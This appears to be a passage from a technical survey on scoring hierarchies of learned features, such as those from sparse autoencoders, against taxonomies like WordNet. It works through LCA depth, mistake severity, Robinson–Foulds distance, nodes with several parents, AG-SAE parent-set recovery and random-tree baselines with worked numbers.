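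Counting steps assumes that each link in a taxonomy covers a similar distance in meaning. Resnik (2011), in *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, gives a counterexample from WordNet, where the link from *phytoplankton* to *living thing* covers a much larger distance than the link from *rabbit ears* to *television antenna*.

Wu–Palmer similarity between siblings also increases with their depth. Two siblings whose parent is at depth $d$ have a similarity of $d/(d+1)$, which is 0.50 at depth 1, 0.80 at depth 4 and 0.91 at depth 10. If lexicographers divided one branch of WordNet into more levels than another, siblings at the bottom of that branch get higher similarity scores.

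Wang and Hirst (2011), in *Refining the Notions of Depth and Density in WordNet-based Semantic Similarity Measures*, tested whether word pairs with deeper LCAs get higher human similarity ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for pairs whose LCA lay at depth 5 or more, but only 0.09 for shallower pairs, which was not statistically significant. People rated *coast* and *shore* 9 out of 10, although their LCA is only four levels below the root. They rated *software* and *computer* 8.5, although the LCA of that pair is the root itself, but they may have been judging whether the words go together rather than whether they have similar meanings.

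Wang and Hirst attribute part of the problem to the uneven spread of nodes. Most WordNet nouns lie near depth 8, with few near the top or bottom, so a step from depth 2 to 3 passes far fewer nodes than a step from 7 to 8. They replace a node's depth with the share of all nodes at or above that depth. On its own, the replacement barely changed the correlation with human ratings, but it consistently improved the similarity measures that use depth.

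Resnik measures similarity by how informative the LCA is, rather than by counting links. The score is $-\log p(c)$, where $c$ is the LCA and $p(c)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen noun in a body of text falls under it. On 28 pairs of nouns, this score correlated with human ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.66 for counting links and 0.90 for a typical person.

This approach suits feature trees well. If the eight animals are equally common, *mammal* has an information value of 1 bit and *carnivore* 2 bits. The chain of five extra nodes above *mammal* would change neither value, so the correlation of information values would stay at 1.00, whereas the correlation of depths fell to 0.73. For a learned tree, a feature's probability could be the share of inputs on which it is active.

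Neither method prevents errors caused by words with several meanings. Resnik's measure scored *tobacco* as more similar to *horse* than to *alcohol* because WordNet also lists *horse* as a narcotic. Anyone who matches features to WordNet by their labels therefore has to choose the right sense of each label before looking up the LCA.

### How severe a mistake is

Image-classification researchers use LCAs to grade errors. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) define the severity of a mistake as the height of the LCA of the true and predicted classes. A node's height is the number of links down to its furthest leaf. In the reference tree, calling a dog a cat has a severity of 1, calling it a horse 2, and calling it a hawk 3. They recommend reading severities as logarithms, since the number of classes under the LCA grows exponentially with its height. Here, LCAs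 at heights 1, 2 and 3 have 2, 4 and 8 animals under them.

Uneven depth distorts this scale too. If the taxonomy gained corgis and greyhounds under *dog*, the height of *carnivore* would rise from 1 to 2, and calling a cat a corgi would be as severe as calling a dog a horse was before. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) reports that in a skewed hierarchy most classes had no other class within a height of 1. Even the mildest mistake then has a high severity, which raises every method's scores.

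Two methods replace the height of the lowest common ancestor (LCA). *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically* (Tygert, Wu and LeCun, 2020) converts the hierarchy into an ultrametric tree, where all leaves are equally far from the root. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) uses $1 - \phi(\mathrm{LCA})/\phi(\text{prediction})$, where the coverage $\phi$ is higher for more specific nodes. Mistaking a Labrador for a golden retriever then receives a smaller penalty than mistaking it for a snake, regardless of how many links separate the classes.

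The average severity also depends on which images it includes. Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes on 100 images, all with a severity of 3. A second classifier makes the same 10 mistakes and also confuses 10 dogs with cats, each with a severity of 1. Its average severity per mistake falls to 2, although it is the worse classifier. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) found this in real systems, which mostly added mild mistakes while the number of severe ones hardly changed.

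The choice of average changes the outcome in Bertinetto and colleagues' results on a 608-class version of ImageNet. One of their training methods reduced the average severity per mistake from 6.97 to 6.58 but raised the error rate from 32% to 37%. As a result, the average over all images, with correct answers counted as 0, worsened from 2.20 to 2.45. The organizers of the ImageNet competition had dropped this second average years earlier because it follows the error rate so closely. Reporting the number of mistakes at each height avoids both problems.

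Error severity, when applied to a dictionary, measures the quality of the features more than the links between them. If the most specific active feature on each photograph counted as the predicted class, the misplaced-leaf tree would have no errors, just as it had perfect dendrogram purity when the classes were the eight animals.

### LCA depth and feature similarity

Grandien and colleagues are the only ones among the sparse-autoencoder studies discussed here to have used a measure of this family. They kept LCA depth for the learned hierarchy but correlated it with the similarity of the two features instead of a second tree. To get that similarity, they averaged the embeddings of the 20 images on which each feature was most active, weighted by its strength, and took the cosine between the two averages. On CLIP, the results were:

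| Autoencoder | Leaves | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 1,884 | 0.187 |
| EWG-SAE (fixed groups of features with different sparsity penalties) | 808 | 0.022 |
| Matryoshka with nested dictionary sizes | 922 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka with nested sparsity limits | 1,971 | 0.252 |
| H-SAE (Muchane and colleagues' design) | 5,776 | 0.077 |

All but the second Matryoshka type produced hierarchies with essentially two levels under an artificial root. In such a hierarchy, two leaves either share a parent, so that their LCA has depth 1, or meet at the root, at depth 0. When one of two correlated quantities has only two values, the formula simplifies to

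$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where $M_1$ is the average similarity of siblings, $M_0$ is the average for all other pairs, $s$ is the standard deviation of the similarities, and $q$ is the share of pairs that are siblings. The correlation therefore tests little beyond whether siblings resemble each other more than other features do. Grandien and colleagues already measure sibling similarity separately, and they point out the close connection.

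The factor $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ makes the five values hard to compare. H-SAE has 361 parents with 16 children each, so only 0.26% of its pairs are siblings and the factor is about 0.05. A correlation of 0.077 therefore means that siblings are about 1.5 standard deviations more similar than other pairs. That gap may be small in absolute terms, and Grandien and colleagues describe H-SAE's sibling similarity as close to random. But a low correlation can result from small families as well as from unrelated siblings. Reporting $M_1$, $M_0$ and $s$ would distinguish these two causes.

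The measure also uses no outside taxonomy, so a hierarchy scores higher for agreeing with CLIP's own similarities, even where people would disagree. One of the extracted hierarchies puts swimming pools and billiard tables under a common *pool* feature, probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for both. If their embeddings are close, this grouping raises the correlation, even though the two would be far apart in WordNet. Replacing the similarities with LCA depths from a taxonomy would give the tree-to-tree correlation calculated above, provided that the leaves have matches in the taxonomy and that a rule picks one LCA for pairs that have two.

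## Features and concepts with more than one parent

The comparisons so far have used hierarchies in which each node has at most one direct parent, but nodes in real taxonomies and learned feature graphs can have more. In WordNet, *dog* has two parents, *canine* and *domestic animal*, and it still has two upward links in Open English Wordnet (2024), a newer edition of the database. According to the documentation of Wn, a software library for such databases, *dog* is 13 links below the root through *canine* but only 8 through *domestic animal*.

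Few WordNet nouns have more than one direct parent. Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, counted 1,421 among the 82,114 noun entries of version 3.0, or 1.7%. Nearly all of these have two parents, and one has five. A larger number of nouns have multiple routes to the root, because everything below a node with several parents inherits all its routes. *Person* has two parents, *organism* and *causal agent*, so every kind of person in WordNet has at least two routes.

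Multiple parents can be much more common in learned graphs than in WordNet. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a graph from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Of the 7,091 features with any parent, 1,670 (23.55%) had more than one. The comparable share for WordNet nouns is 1.9%. The learned share was 24.82% when they switched to biomedical text, and 32.81% for a different model with a larger dictionary. These figures depend on the thresholds for accepting a parent, so they are weak evidence about the exact share in any model.

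### A second parent for dogs and cats

Suppose the reference tree gains a node *pet* directly under *animal*, with links down to *dog* and *cat*. Both now have two parents, *carnivore* and *pet*. The result is a graph with 16 nodes, 17 links and 22 ancestor pairs.

Tree edit distance can't use this graph directly. The usual workaround is to unfold the graph into a tree that has one copy of each node for every path from the root. The unfolded reference has 18 nodes, including two for dog and two for cat. The table gives scores for five learned trees, using the unfolded reference for the edit distance and the original graph for the other measures.

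| Learned tree | Edit distance | Robinson–Foulds | Ancestor F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference tree, without *pet* | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| *Carnivore* keeps dog and cat, *pet* has no children | 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| *Pet* keeps dog and cat, *carnivore* has no children | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| *Pet* keeps dog, *carnivore* keeps cat | 2 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| *Pet* sits between *carnivore* and its two children | 4 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

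The original tree needs three insertions: *pet*, a second *dog* and a second *cat*. Unfolding also counts some errors more than once. A learned graph that lacked *dog* would be two edits away from the unfolded reference, while one that lacked *horse* would be one edit away. In Open English Wordnet, *dog* has 18 direct children, and unfolding copies all of them and everything below them. The copies multiply when nodes with two parents lie below one another, so ten such nodes in a row produce 1,024 copies of the lowest one.

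Robinson–Foulds distance needs no unfolding, because a node in a graph still has a set of leaves below it. But *pet* and *carnivore* have the same two leaves, so they contribute a single cluster, and the original tree gets a perfect 0. Counting repeated clusters separately would raise its distance to 1. The blind spot would also disappear in a larger taxonomy where *pet* included goldfish and *carnivore* included wolves. (For this column, a *pet* or *carnivore* node without children drops out before the comparison, since it matches no leaf of the reference.)

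A tree of 16 nodes has 15 edges, so it can match at most 15 of the 17 reference edges, which gives an F1 of 0.94. A tree can include all 22 ancestor pairs, but only by adding false ones. Without false pairs, it can include at most 20, because *dog* can't be below both *carnivore* and *pet* unless one of those is below the other. Placing *pet* under *carnivore* recovers all 22 pairs but adds two false ones, which put *pet* below *carnivore* and *mammal*. This tree has the highest ancestor F1 in the table and the worst edit distance.

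Edge F1 is the same whichever parent the dog and cat keep. Ancestor F1 is higher if they keep *carnivore*, but only because that path to the root has one more node. Adding a level above *pet* could shrink or remove this difference without changing which parent is more important in the model.

Dendrogram purity can be applied to graphs by using the smallest cluster containing two leaves instead of the smallest subtree. *Learning Graph Representation via Formal Concept Analysis* (2018) calculates purity in a similar way, over a set of clusters that group objects by shared attributes. The reference classes still can't overlap, so *pet* and *carnivore* could not both be classes in one calculation. A bigger problem is that overlapping clusters make a perfect score easy to get. A graph with a separate node above each of the 28 pairs of animals would have a purity of 1 at every cut, because any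 two mammals would have a cluster to themselves. Nested clusters can't give every pair its own cluster, so purity is a much weaker test for graphs than for trees.

### Two lowest common ancestors

In the new reference, *dog* and *cat* have two lowest common ancestors, *carnivore* at depth 2 and *pet* at depth 1, because neither node lies above the other. Any measure that uses the depth of the lowest common ancestor therefore needs a rule for choosing between them. Choosing the deeper node keeps the correlation with the original tree's depths at 1, while choosing the shallower one lowers it to 0.97. All 56 triplets are unaffected, because *dog* and *cat* still join each other before they join anything else.

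Depth is also ambiguous in a graph, since a node can be close to the root by one route and far from it by another. In NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet_lch*, a manual page for a language-processing library, the LCA of *policeman* and *chef* is *person* by default. If depth means the shortest route to the root, the LCA becomes *organism*, even though *organism* is a parent of *person* and so can't be the lower of the two. This happens because *person* has a short route to the root through *causal agent*, which makes it count as the higher node. Measuring depth by the longest route avoids this error, since a child's longest route is always longer than its parent's.

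Ties can remain. For one sense of *body* and *sidereal day*, the same software returns both *attribute* and *measure* under either rule. An evaluation that takes the first result without reporting the tie would depend on the software's listing order.

Kosmopoulos and colleagues treat the LCA in a graph as a set and choose its members by the shortest path between the two labels. For a dog labelled as a cat, the paths through *carnivore* and *pet* both have two links, so both nodes enter the comparison. The true set is *dog*, *carnivore* and *pet*, the predicted set is *cat*, *carnivore* and *pet*, and precision and recall are both 2/3. Because one shared ancestor is enough to connect the two labels, they then remove redundant ancestors, which brings the score back to 1/2, as in the tree. In their worked example, this step lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.5. Finding the best selection takes a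 lot of computation in large graphs, so they use an approximation.

Hierarchical precision and recall with all ancestors need no such choice, but every extra parent changes the scores. The score for calling a dog a cat rises from 2/3 to 3/4, because the labels now share *pet* as well as *carnivore* and *mammal*. The F1 for calling a dog a horse falls from 0.33 to 0.29, because *dog* has gained an ancestor that *horse* lacks.

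### Distances for networks

Biologists have a similar problem when species hybridize or exchange genes, because the species' evolutionary history is then a network in which some nodes have several parents. Cardona and colleagues review the early attempts to extend Robinson–Foulds distance to such networks.

One attempt divides the leaves into three groups for each link, instead of two groups inside and outside a cluster. The first group contains the leaves that can be reached from the root only through the link's lower node. The second contains leaves below that node that can also be reached by another route, and the third contains the rest. In the *pet* graph, *mammal* has horse and cow in the first group and dog and cat in the second, while in the original tree all four are in the first. The distance averages the share of unmatched divisions in the two networks. Its simplest version is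 about 0.13 here, so it detects the second parent that ordinary clusters miss.

However, Cardona and colleagues point out that this distance can be 0 between different networks. Suppose a dictionary learned two identical *pet* features, both above *dog* and *cat*. The duplicate would add no new division, so the distance from the reference would still be 0.

Another approach lists every tree that can be made from each graph by keeping one parent per node, then compares the two lists. The *pet* graph contains four such trees, because *dog* and *cat* each have two parents. For WordNet's nouns, the number of trees has more than 400 digits.

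Cardona and colleagues count routes instead. For each node $v$, they record a vector $\mu(v)$ with the number of paths from $v$ to each leaf. In the *pet* graph, *carnivore* and *pet* both have one path to *dog* and one to *cat*. The root has two paths to each of these animals and one to each of the other six:

$$\mu(\textit{animal}) = (2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).$$

The distance is the number of vectors in either network that have no match in the other, with repeated vectors counted separately. The original tree lacks one copy of the *carnivore* vector and has a different vector for the root, so its distance is 3. The duplicate *pet* feature would also add 3, since it creates another copy and changes the root's vector again. For two ordinary trees without single-child nodes, this count equals the Robinson–Foulds distance.

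Cardona and colleagues proved that a distance of 0 means identical networks, provided that every internal node has at least one child with no other parent. The *pet* graph fails this condition because both children of *carnivore* are also children of *pet*. Adding *wolf* under *carnivore* and *goldfish* under *pet* would satisfy it. Learned graphs with many shared children will often fail it. The count is then still easy to compute, but a 0 no longer guarantees a match. Like Robinson–Foulds distance, the count also ignores the names of internal nodes. A learned graph that put *pet* under *mammal* and *carnivore* directly under *animal* would be at distance 0.

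### Trees with repeated labels

Unfolding avoids networks but creates trees in which several leaves have the same name. Computing the Robinson–Foulds distance between two such trees requires deciding which copy of *dog* in the first corresponds to which copy in the second. In *The Complexity of Comparing Multiply-Labelled Trees by Extending Phylogenetic-Tree Metrics*, Lafond, El-Mabrouk and colleagues (2018) define the distance as the minimum over all pairings of the copies and prove that computing it is NP-complete, even for binary trees. The same holds for the path-difference distance, which adds up the differences between the two trees in the path length between each pair of leaves.

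The proofs use the extreme case where every leaf has the same label, so feature graphs should usually be easier. With two dogs and two cats in each tree, there are only four pairings to try. The number of pairings grows quickly with more copies, but Lafond and colleagues also give an algorithm for Robinson–Foulds that is practical for trees of any size when the distance is small. Their definition requires both trees to have the same number of copies of each label, so it can't compare the original tree, which has one dog, with the unfolded reference, which has two.

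The maximum agreement subtree avoids both difficulties. It is the largest set of leaves on which two trees have the same structure. For two trees with repeated labels, it can be found in polynomial time, even if they have different numbers of leaves. The original tree agrees with the unfolded reference on 8 of the unfolded reference's 10 leaves. The measure also penalizes isolated errors only lightly. The misplaced-leaf tree agrees with the original reference on 7 of 8 leaves, because the two trees match once the dog is removed.

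### Exact parent-set recovery

A stricter measure counts a node as correct only if the learned graph gives it exactly the right set of direct parents, so a node missing one of its two parents is wrong. In the *pet* example, no tree can get more than 13 of the 15 nodes below the root right, since *dog* and *cat* always fail.

Shen and colleagues used this measure to test the Adaptive Graph Sparse Autoencoder (AG-SAE), which they designed to learn features and their parents together. Most methods add links one pair at a time. AG-SAE evaluates whole sets of parents. A set $P$ qualifies as the parents of a child $c$ only if all its members are usually active when the child is, and if their combined contribution resembles the child's:

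$$S(c,P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\| z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p \big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\| z_c d_c \|^2}.$$

Here $z$ is a feature's strength, $d$ is its direction, and the averages cover inputs on which the child is active. The set must beat all its own subsets and all other candidate sets of the same size by a fixed margin. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which excludes redundant copies. AG-SAE then adjusts the dictionary to fit the graph, recomputes the graph from the new dictionary, and repeats until both stabilize.

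One three-parent relation in the Gemma graph is an example of what the method is meant to find. The child is active on references to appellants in lawsuits. Its parents cover appellate language, forms of the word *appeal*, and parties to litigation. The child is active at 484 positions and all three parents are active together at 448, with 442 positions in common. The child is active on at most 38% of any single parent's activations. It is therefore close to the overlap of its parents, much as a dog is roughly a canine that is also a domestic animal. Keeping only the best parent would lower the fit to the child's contribution from 0.55 to 0.25.

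Nobody knows the true graph for a real model, so Shen and colleagues tested exact recovery on artificial data with 24 features. Eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two, and a child could be active only when all its parents were. They also prepared 32 hard negatives, meaning plausible but wrong answers:

- Four were links to features that were merely correlated with the child. These were active 70% of the time when the child was, compared with 8% overall.
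- Twelve were direct links to more distant ancestors.
- Sixteen were incomplete parent sets, containing just one of a feature's two parents.

A feature counted as found if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the true direction. A parent set counted as exact only if the child and all its parents were found.

| Method | Features found (of 24) | Exact parent sets (of 24) | Sets with 0 / 1 / 2 parents | Hard negatives rejected (of 32) |
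|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 24 | 8 | 8 / 0 / 0 | not applicable |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 | 8 | 8 / 0 / 0 | not applicable |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 28 |
| HSAE (Luo and colleagues' design) | 23 | 10 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 25 |
| AG-SAE | 24 | 24 | 8 / 8 / 8 | 32 |

Good features are not evidence of a good hierarchy. The standard autoencoder found every feature, and its reconstruction was as good as AG-SAE's, but it produced no links between features. It therefore got the parent sets right only for the eight features that have no parents.

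The results for Tree SAE and HSAE partly reflect the scoring. A method that allows only one parent per feature can recover at most 16 of the 24 sets. If it chose a true parent for each of the eight two-parent features, it would also fail eight hard negatives. Tree SAE rejected more hard negatives than HSAE despite finding fewer than half as many features, which suggests that a method can avoid forbidden links by proposing few correct ones. The one-parent limit does not explain why both methods recovered only two of the eight single-parent sets, since a tree can represent those.

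AG-SAE got a perfect score on data that suited its test. Related features had correlated directions, and $S(c,P)$ is high only when a child points partly the same way as its parents. If a dog feature were perpendicular to its only parent, a mammal feature, and both had a strength of 1, the score would be 1 − 2 = −1, and AG-SAE would reject a true parent. If the dog feature were an equal mix of the mammal direction and a perpendicular one, the score would be 0.41.

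The experiment also leaves out an obvious competitor, a graph built from the standard autoencoder's co-activations. In these data, a child's ancestors are always active when the child is, while a merely correlated feature is active 70% of the time. If the learned features were active on the right inputs, applying a threshold of 0.9 and then removing direct links that a longer path implies could therefore recover most or all of the parent sets. Shen and colleagues did compare AG-SAE with a graph added after training on real activations, and AG-SAE's links still passed more of their checks.

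### Keeping only the best parent

Many studies avoid the problem by keeping only the highest-scoring parent of each feature. Shen and colleagues turned one of their Matryoshka baselines into a tree this way, as earlier work had done to draw the hierarchy. Every tree metric can then be used, but small differences in scores can determine the structure. If *dog* had a co-activation of 0.97 with *pet* and 0.96 with *carnivore*, and *cat* had the same two values swapped, the two animals would end up on different branches. This is the fourth tree in the *pet* table, which has a Robinson–Foulds distance of 3 even though nothing in it is false.

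Edge precision is the safest score for such a tree because it counts any of a node's true parents as correct. It is 1.00 for all three trees in which *dog* and *cat* each keep one of their two parents. Reports should give recall alongside its maximum possible value, 15/17 here, so that readers can distinguish gaps in the dictionary from gaps caused by the one-parent rule.

### Cross-cutting structure

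Some categories cut across each other, so no choice of best parent can preserve them all. *Iterative Optimization and Simplification of Hierarchical Clusterings* gives the example of dividing animals into mammals, birds and reptiles, or into carnivores, herbivores and omnivores. A tree has to put one division on top and split the groups in the other across its branches, while a graph can hold both. *DAG-Structured Clustering by Nearest Neighbors* (Monath, Zaheer and colleagues, 2021) gives the same reason for clustering data into graphs instead of trees.

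Suppose a learned tree first divides the eight animals into predators (carnivores and raptors) and prey (hoofed animals and songbirds), but keeps the four middle nodes and everything below them from the original reference tree. Every link is true, yet ancestor precision and recall are both 0.40, and only 24 of the 56 triplets agree with the reference. The misplaced-leaf tree, which puts a dog under raptors, scores higher, with ancestor precision and recall of 0.90 and 37 matching triplets.

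If the reference were a graph that included both divisions, each middle node would have two parents, such as *mammal* and *predator* for *carnivore*. The original tree and the predator tree would each contain 20 of the graph's 32 ancestor pairs, for an F1 of 0.77. So a low score against a single tree can mean that a model organizes concepts by a different, equally valid principle.

People's knowledge of animals has this kind of structure. In *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy*, McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe analysed ratings of 50 mammals on 85 properties. Hierarchical clustering grouped the weasel with squirrels and other small mammals, although its ratings were almost as similar to those of the fox and some other predators. In another study they describe, people judged a mammal and a bird to be more alike if they were similar in size or ferocity, which no tree with separate mammal and bird branches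 can represent.

McClelland and colleagues also show that you can't tell from the tree alone whether its branches share a property. They made two small datasets, each with two mammals and two birds. In the first, a single predator property divided both pairs. In the second, one property divided the mammals and an unrelated one divided the birds. Clustering gave the same tree for both. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of data into independent dimensions, found one extra dimension in the first dataset and two in the second. For a dictionary, the equivalent check is whether one predator feature is active on both dogs and eagles, or whether each branch has its own.

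Koeva and Hristov, by contrast, argue that a concept has only one true parent and that WordNet's additional links mostly express other relations. For example, oxygen is a chemical element, and its additional parent, *gas*, describes its form. Silicon is also an element, and its additional parent, *semiconductor*, describes its function. Some links are redundant, such as the one from helium to *chemical element*, which already lies above helium's other parent, *noble gas*. They propose 1,638 changes that would leave every noun with a single parent, including 431 links relabelled as functions and 388 as characteristics.

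A cleaned-up WordNet would make every tree metric easier to apply, but the distinction it draws between kinds and forms or functions is hard to test on learned features. Koeva and Hristov acknowledge that their new relations still pass the usual test for a parent. For example, if something is hydrogen, it is also a gas. Co-activation measures only this inclusion, so it can't make the distinction. A feature graph that linked *hydrogen* to both *element* and *gas* would lose precision against the cleaned-up version for the link to *gas*, which the original WordNet counts as correct.

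## What a random or trivial tree would score

The misplaced-leaf tree has a dendrogram purity of 0.78 for the division into mammals and birds, while trees with randomly arranged leaves average 0.62. A raw score means little unless you compare it with the score of a tree that contains no information about the taxonomy. Two useful baselines are the reference tree with its leaf names shuffled and the star tree, in which every leaf is directly under the root.

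### Shuffled leaves

For the first baseline, keep the reference tree's shape and the names of its internal nodes, and assign the eight animals to the leaves at random. The average scores can be worked out exactly. For Robinson–Foulds distance, count the clusters that survive by luck:

1. The shuffled tree has 4 sibling pairs, out of 28 possible pairs of animals. A given reference pair, such as dog and cat, is therefore among them with probability 4/28 = 1/7. The reference has four such pairs, so 4/7 of a pair survives on average.
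2. The shuffled tree also has 2 clusters of four animals, out of 70 possible sets of four. The *mammal* cluster survives with probability 2/70 = 1/35, as does the *bird* cluster, which adds 2/35.
3. The total is 22/35, or 0.63 shared clusters. Each tree has six, so the normalized distance is 1 − (2 × 0.63)/12 = 0.90.

For purity at the cut into mammals and birds, take any two mammals and see where they meet:

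1. With probability 1/7 they are siblings, and the share of mammals in their subtree is 1.
2. With probability 2/7 they are in the same half of the tree but are not siblings. Their subtree has two other leaves, drawn from six animals of which two are mammals, so it contains 2 + 2/3 mammals on average. The share is 2/3.
3. With probability 4/7 they meet at the root, where the share is 1/2.

The average is 1/7 + 4/21 + 2/7 = 13/21, or 0.62. At the cut into four small groups, the three shares are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the average is 3/7, or 0.43.

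Each triplet agrees by chance with probability 1/3. For ancestor pairs, a leaf has the correct top-level ancestor with probability 1/2 and the correct middle node with probability 1/4, so 6 of the 16 pairs with leaves are correct on average. The four pairs between internal nodes are always correct because their names stay in place. On average, then, 10 of the 20 pairs are correct, and precision and recall are both 0.50.

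| Measure | Shuffled reference | Star tree | Shallow | Misplaced-leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | at most 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Normalized Robinson–Foulds | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Purity, mammals and birds | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Purity, four small groups | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Triplet agreement, out of all 56 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Ancestor F1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

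The edit distance for shuffled trees is an upper bound. On average, two of the eight animals land in their correct group of two, and relabelling the other six always repairs the tree, though fewer edits are sometimes enough.

The star tree needs six insertions to match the reference, resolves no triplets and has no ancestor pairs, so its ancestor recall is 0. It scores worse than the shuffled tree on most measures even though it contains no errors. It does about as well on edit distance, because each missing node and each relabelled leaf counts as one edit.

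### Rescaled scores

The usual correction puts chance at 0 and a perfect tree at 1:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{perfect} - \text{chance}}.$$

For a distance, where a perfect tree scores 0, this equals 1 minus the ratio of the distance to its chance value. It is negative when a tree does worse than chance.

The first two columns of results below use the shuffled reference tree as the baseline for both learned trees. The last two use each learned tree's own shape, with its leaves shuffled.

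| Measure | Shallow | Misplaced-leaf | Shallow, own shape | Misplaced-leaf, own shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson–Foulds | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Purity, mammals and birds | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Purity, four small groups | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Triplet agreement | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Ancestor F1 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A shared baseline cannot reverse the ranking on any one measure, since it rescales both trees' scores in the same way. It does change how far apart the trees look and makes different measures easier to compare. For example, the shallow tree scores 0.50 on both Robinson–Foulds distance and purity for the four small groups. After rescaling, its Robinson–Foulds score is almost halfway from chance to perfect, while its purity is barely above chance.

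The shallow tree's ancestor F1 is the most misleading number in the table. It is 0.57, close to the chance value of 0.50, but all 8 of the tree's ancestor pairs are correct, while the average shuffled tree has 10 correct pairs and 10 false ones. Precision and recall show this difference. The shallow tree's precision is 1.00, twice the chance value, and its recall is 0.40, which is below chance. Smith's *Contextualizing tree distances* counts missing and wrong information separately for the same reason.

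Another useful baseline keeps the shallow tree's shape but shuffles its eight leaves. On average, half of its 8 pairs are then correct, which gives an F1 of only 0.29. This baseline is fairer for testing whether the leaves are in the right places, because a tree with few internal nodes has few chances to be right by luck. A perfect score is still 1, so the tree still loses points for its missing middle nodes.

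### Saturation

On larger trees, almost every random tree is at or near the maximum Robinson–Foulds distance, so the distance stops distinguishing between bad trees. Bryant and Steel (2008), in *Computing the Distribution of a Tree Metric*, worked out how to calculate the full distribution for binary trees without a root. They computed it for trees of 5 to 50 leaves and report that at least 99% of random trees were at the maximum distance or one step below it. (Their formulas give 93% for five or six leaves, so the figure must apply to the larger trees.)

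They also found that the number of non-trivial groupings a random tree shares with a given tree approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $c/2n$, where $n$ is the number of leaves and $c$ is the number of sibling pairs of leaves, which biologists call cherries. For a typical random tree the mean is 1/8, so about 88% of other random trees share no non-trivial groupings with it, close to the 86% in Smith's test on trees with 11 leaves. Quartet distance reaches its maximum far less often, for only one tree in 100,000 according to Smith (2021), *Robust Analysis of Phylogenetic Tree Space*.

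Rescaling does not fix saturation. If the chance distance is 0.99, the rescaled score is almost exactly one minus the raw distance, and a tree with one badly misplaced leaf can still score like a random one, as in the ten-leaf example from Böcker and colleagues. But under saturation, even a few matches are strong evidence that a tree is better than random. If the mean number of shared groupings is 1/8, only about 3 in 10,000 random trees share three or more. A large feature tree with a Robinson–Foulds distance of 0.95 could therefore be far from the taxonomy and still match it far better than chance.

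### Shape and size

Baselines from one tree do not apply to another. The table compares the eight-leaf reference tree with a balanced binary tree of 128 leaves, each scored against its own shuffles.

| Measure | 8 leaves | 128 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized Robinson–Foulds | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| Purity, two large classes | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Purity, classes of two leaves | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Triplet agreement | 0.33 | 0.33 |
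| Ancestor precision, internal names kept | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ancestor precision, all names below the root shuffled | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A purity of 0.43 is therefore no better than chance in the small tree but would be an excellent result in the large one. Ancestor precision stays at 0.50 only because the shuffle leaves the links between internal nodes intact. In the large tree, those links account for 516 of the average 642 correct pairs.

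A tree's shape affects its average distance to a random tree, even when its size is fixed. An unrooted binary tree with six leaves has either two or three cherries. Bryant and Steel's formulas give an average distance of 5.26 with two cherries and 5.14 with three, out of a maximum of 6. The difference arises because a random tree is more likely to match small groups by chance, and a balanced tree has more of them. *Combinatorics of k-Interval Cospeciation for Cophylogeny* (2014) points out that if a tree grows while its number of cherries stays fixed, the share of random trees at the maximum distance approaches 100%.

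Pompei and colleagues scored ten random trees for each language family, and the results show how much a coarse reference can improve a tree's score. Their score measures contradicted clusters, so lower is better. Random trees averaged 0.79 for African families and 0.91 for Eurasian ones, while the best method averaged 0.27 and 0.30. Dividing the best method's averages by the random ones gives 0.35 for Africa and 0.33 for Eurasia. The gap is small either way, but the method's lower raw score for Africa came from reference classifications that are easier to agree with.

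Each baseline also applies to only one measure. In *On the evolutionary history of a simulated disc galaxy*, de Brito Silva, Jofré and colleagues (2023) state that two random trees normally differ by 80% and call their measure Robinson–Foulds distance, but their software computed an information-based version. Anyone who used 80% as the baseline for the ordinary distance would mistake many random trees for unusually bad ones.

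### A sound null test

Draganov and Skiena's shuffling of leaf names, which they used on language trees, is a permutation test, and it suits feature trees too. If $b$ of $N$ shuffled copies score at least as well as the learned tree, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}.$$

The random baseline should shuffle the names of the leaves while keeping the learned tree's shape, the set of matched leaves, the taxonomy and the pruning rule fixed. For measures that use internal names, either of two shuffles is reasonable. Shuffling only the leaf names tests whether the leaves lie under the right named features, while shuffling every name below the root also tests the links between those features. A report should specify which shuffle it used, since the baselines can be as far apart as 0.50 and 0.11.

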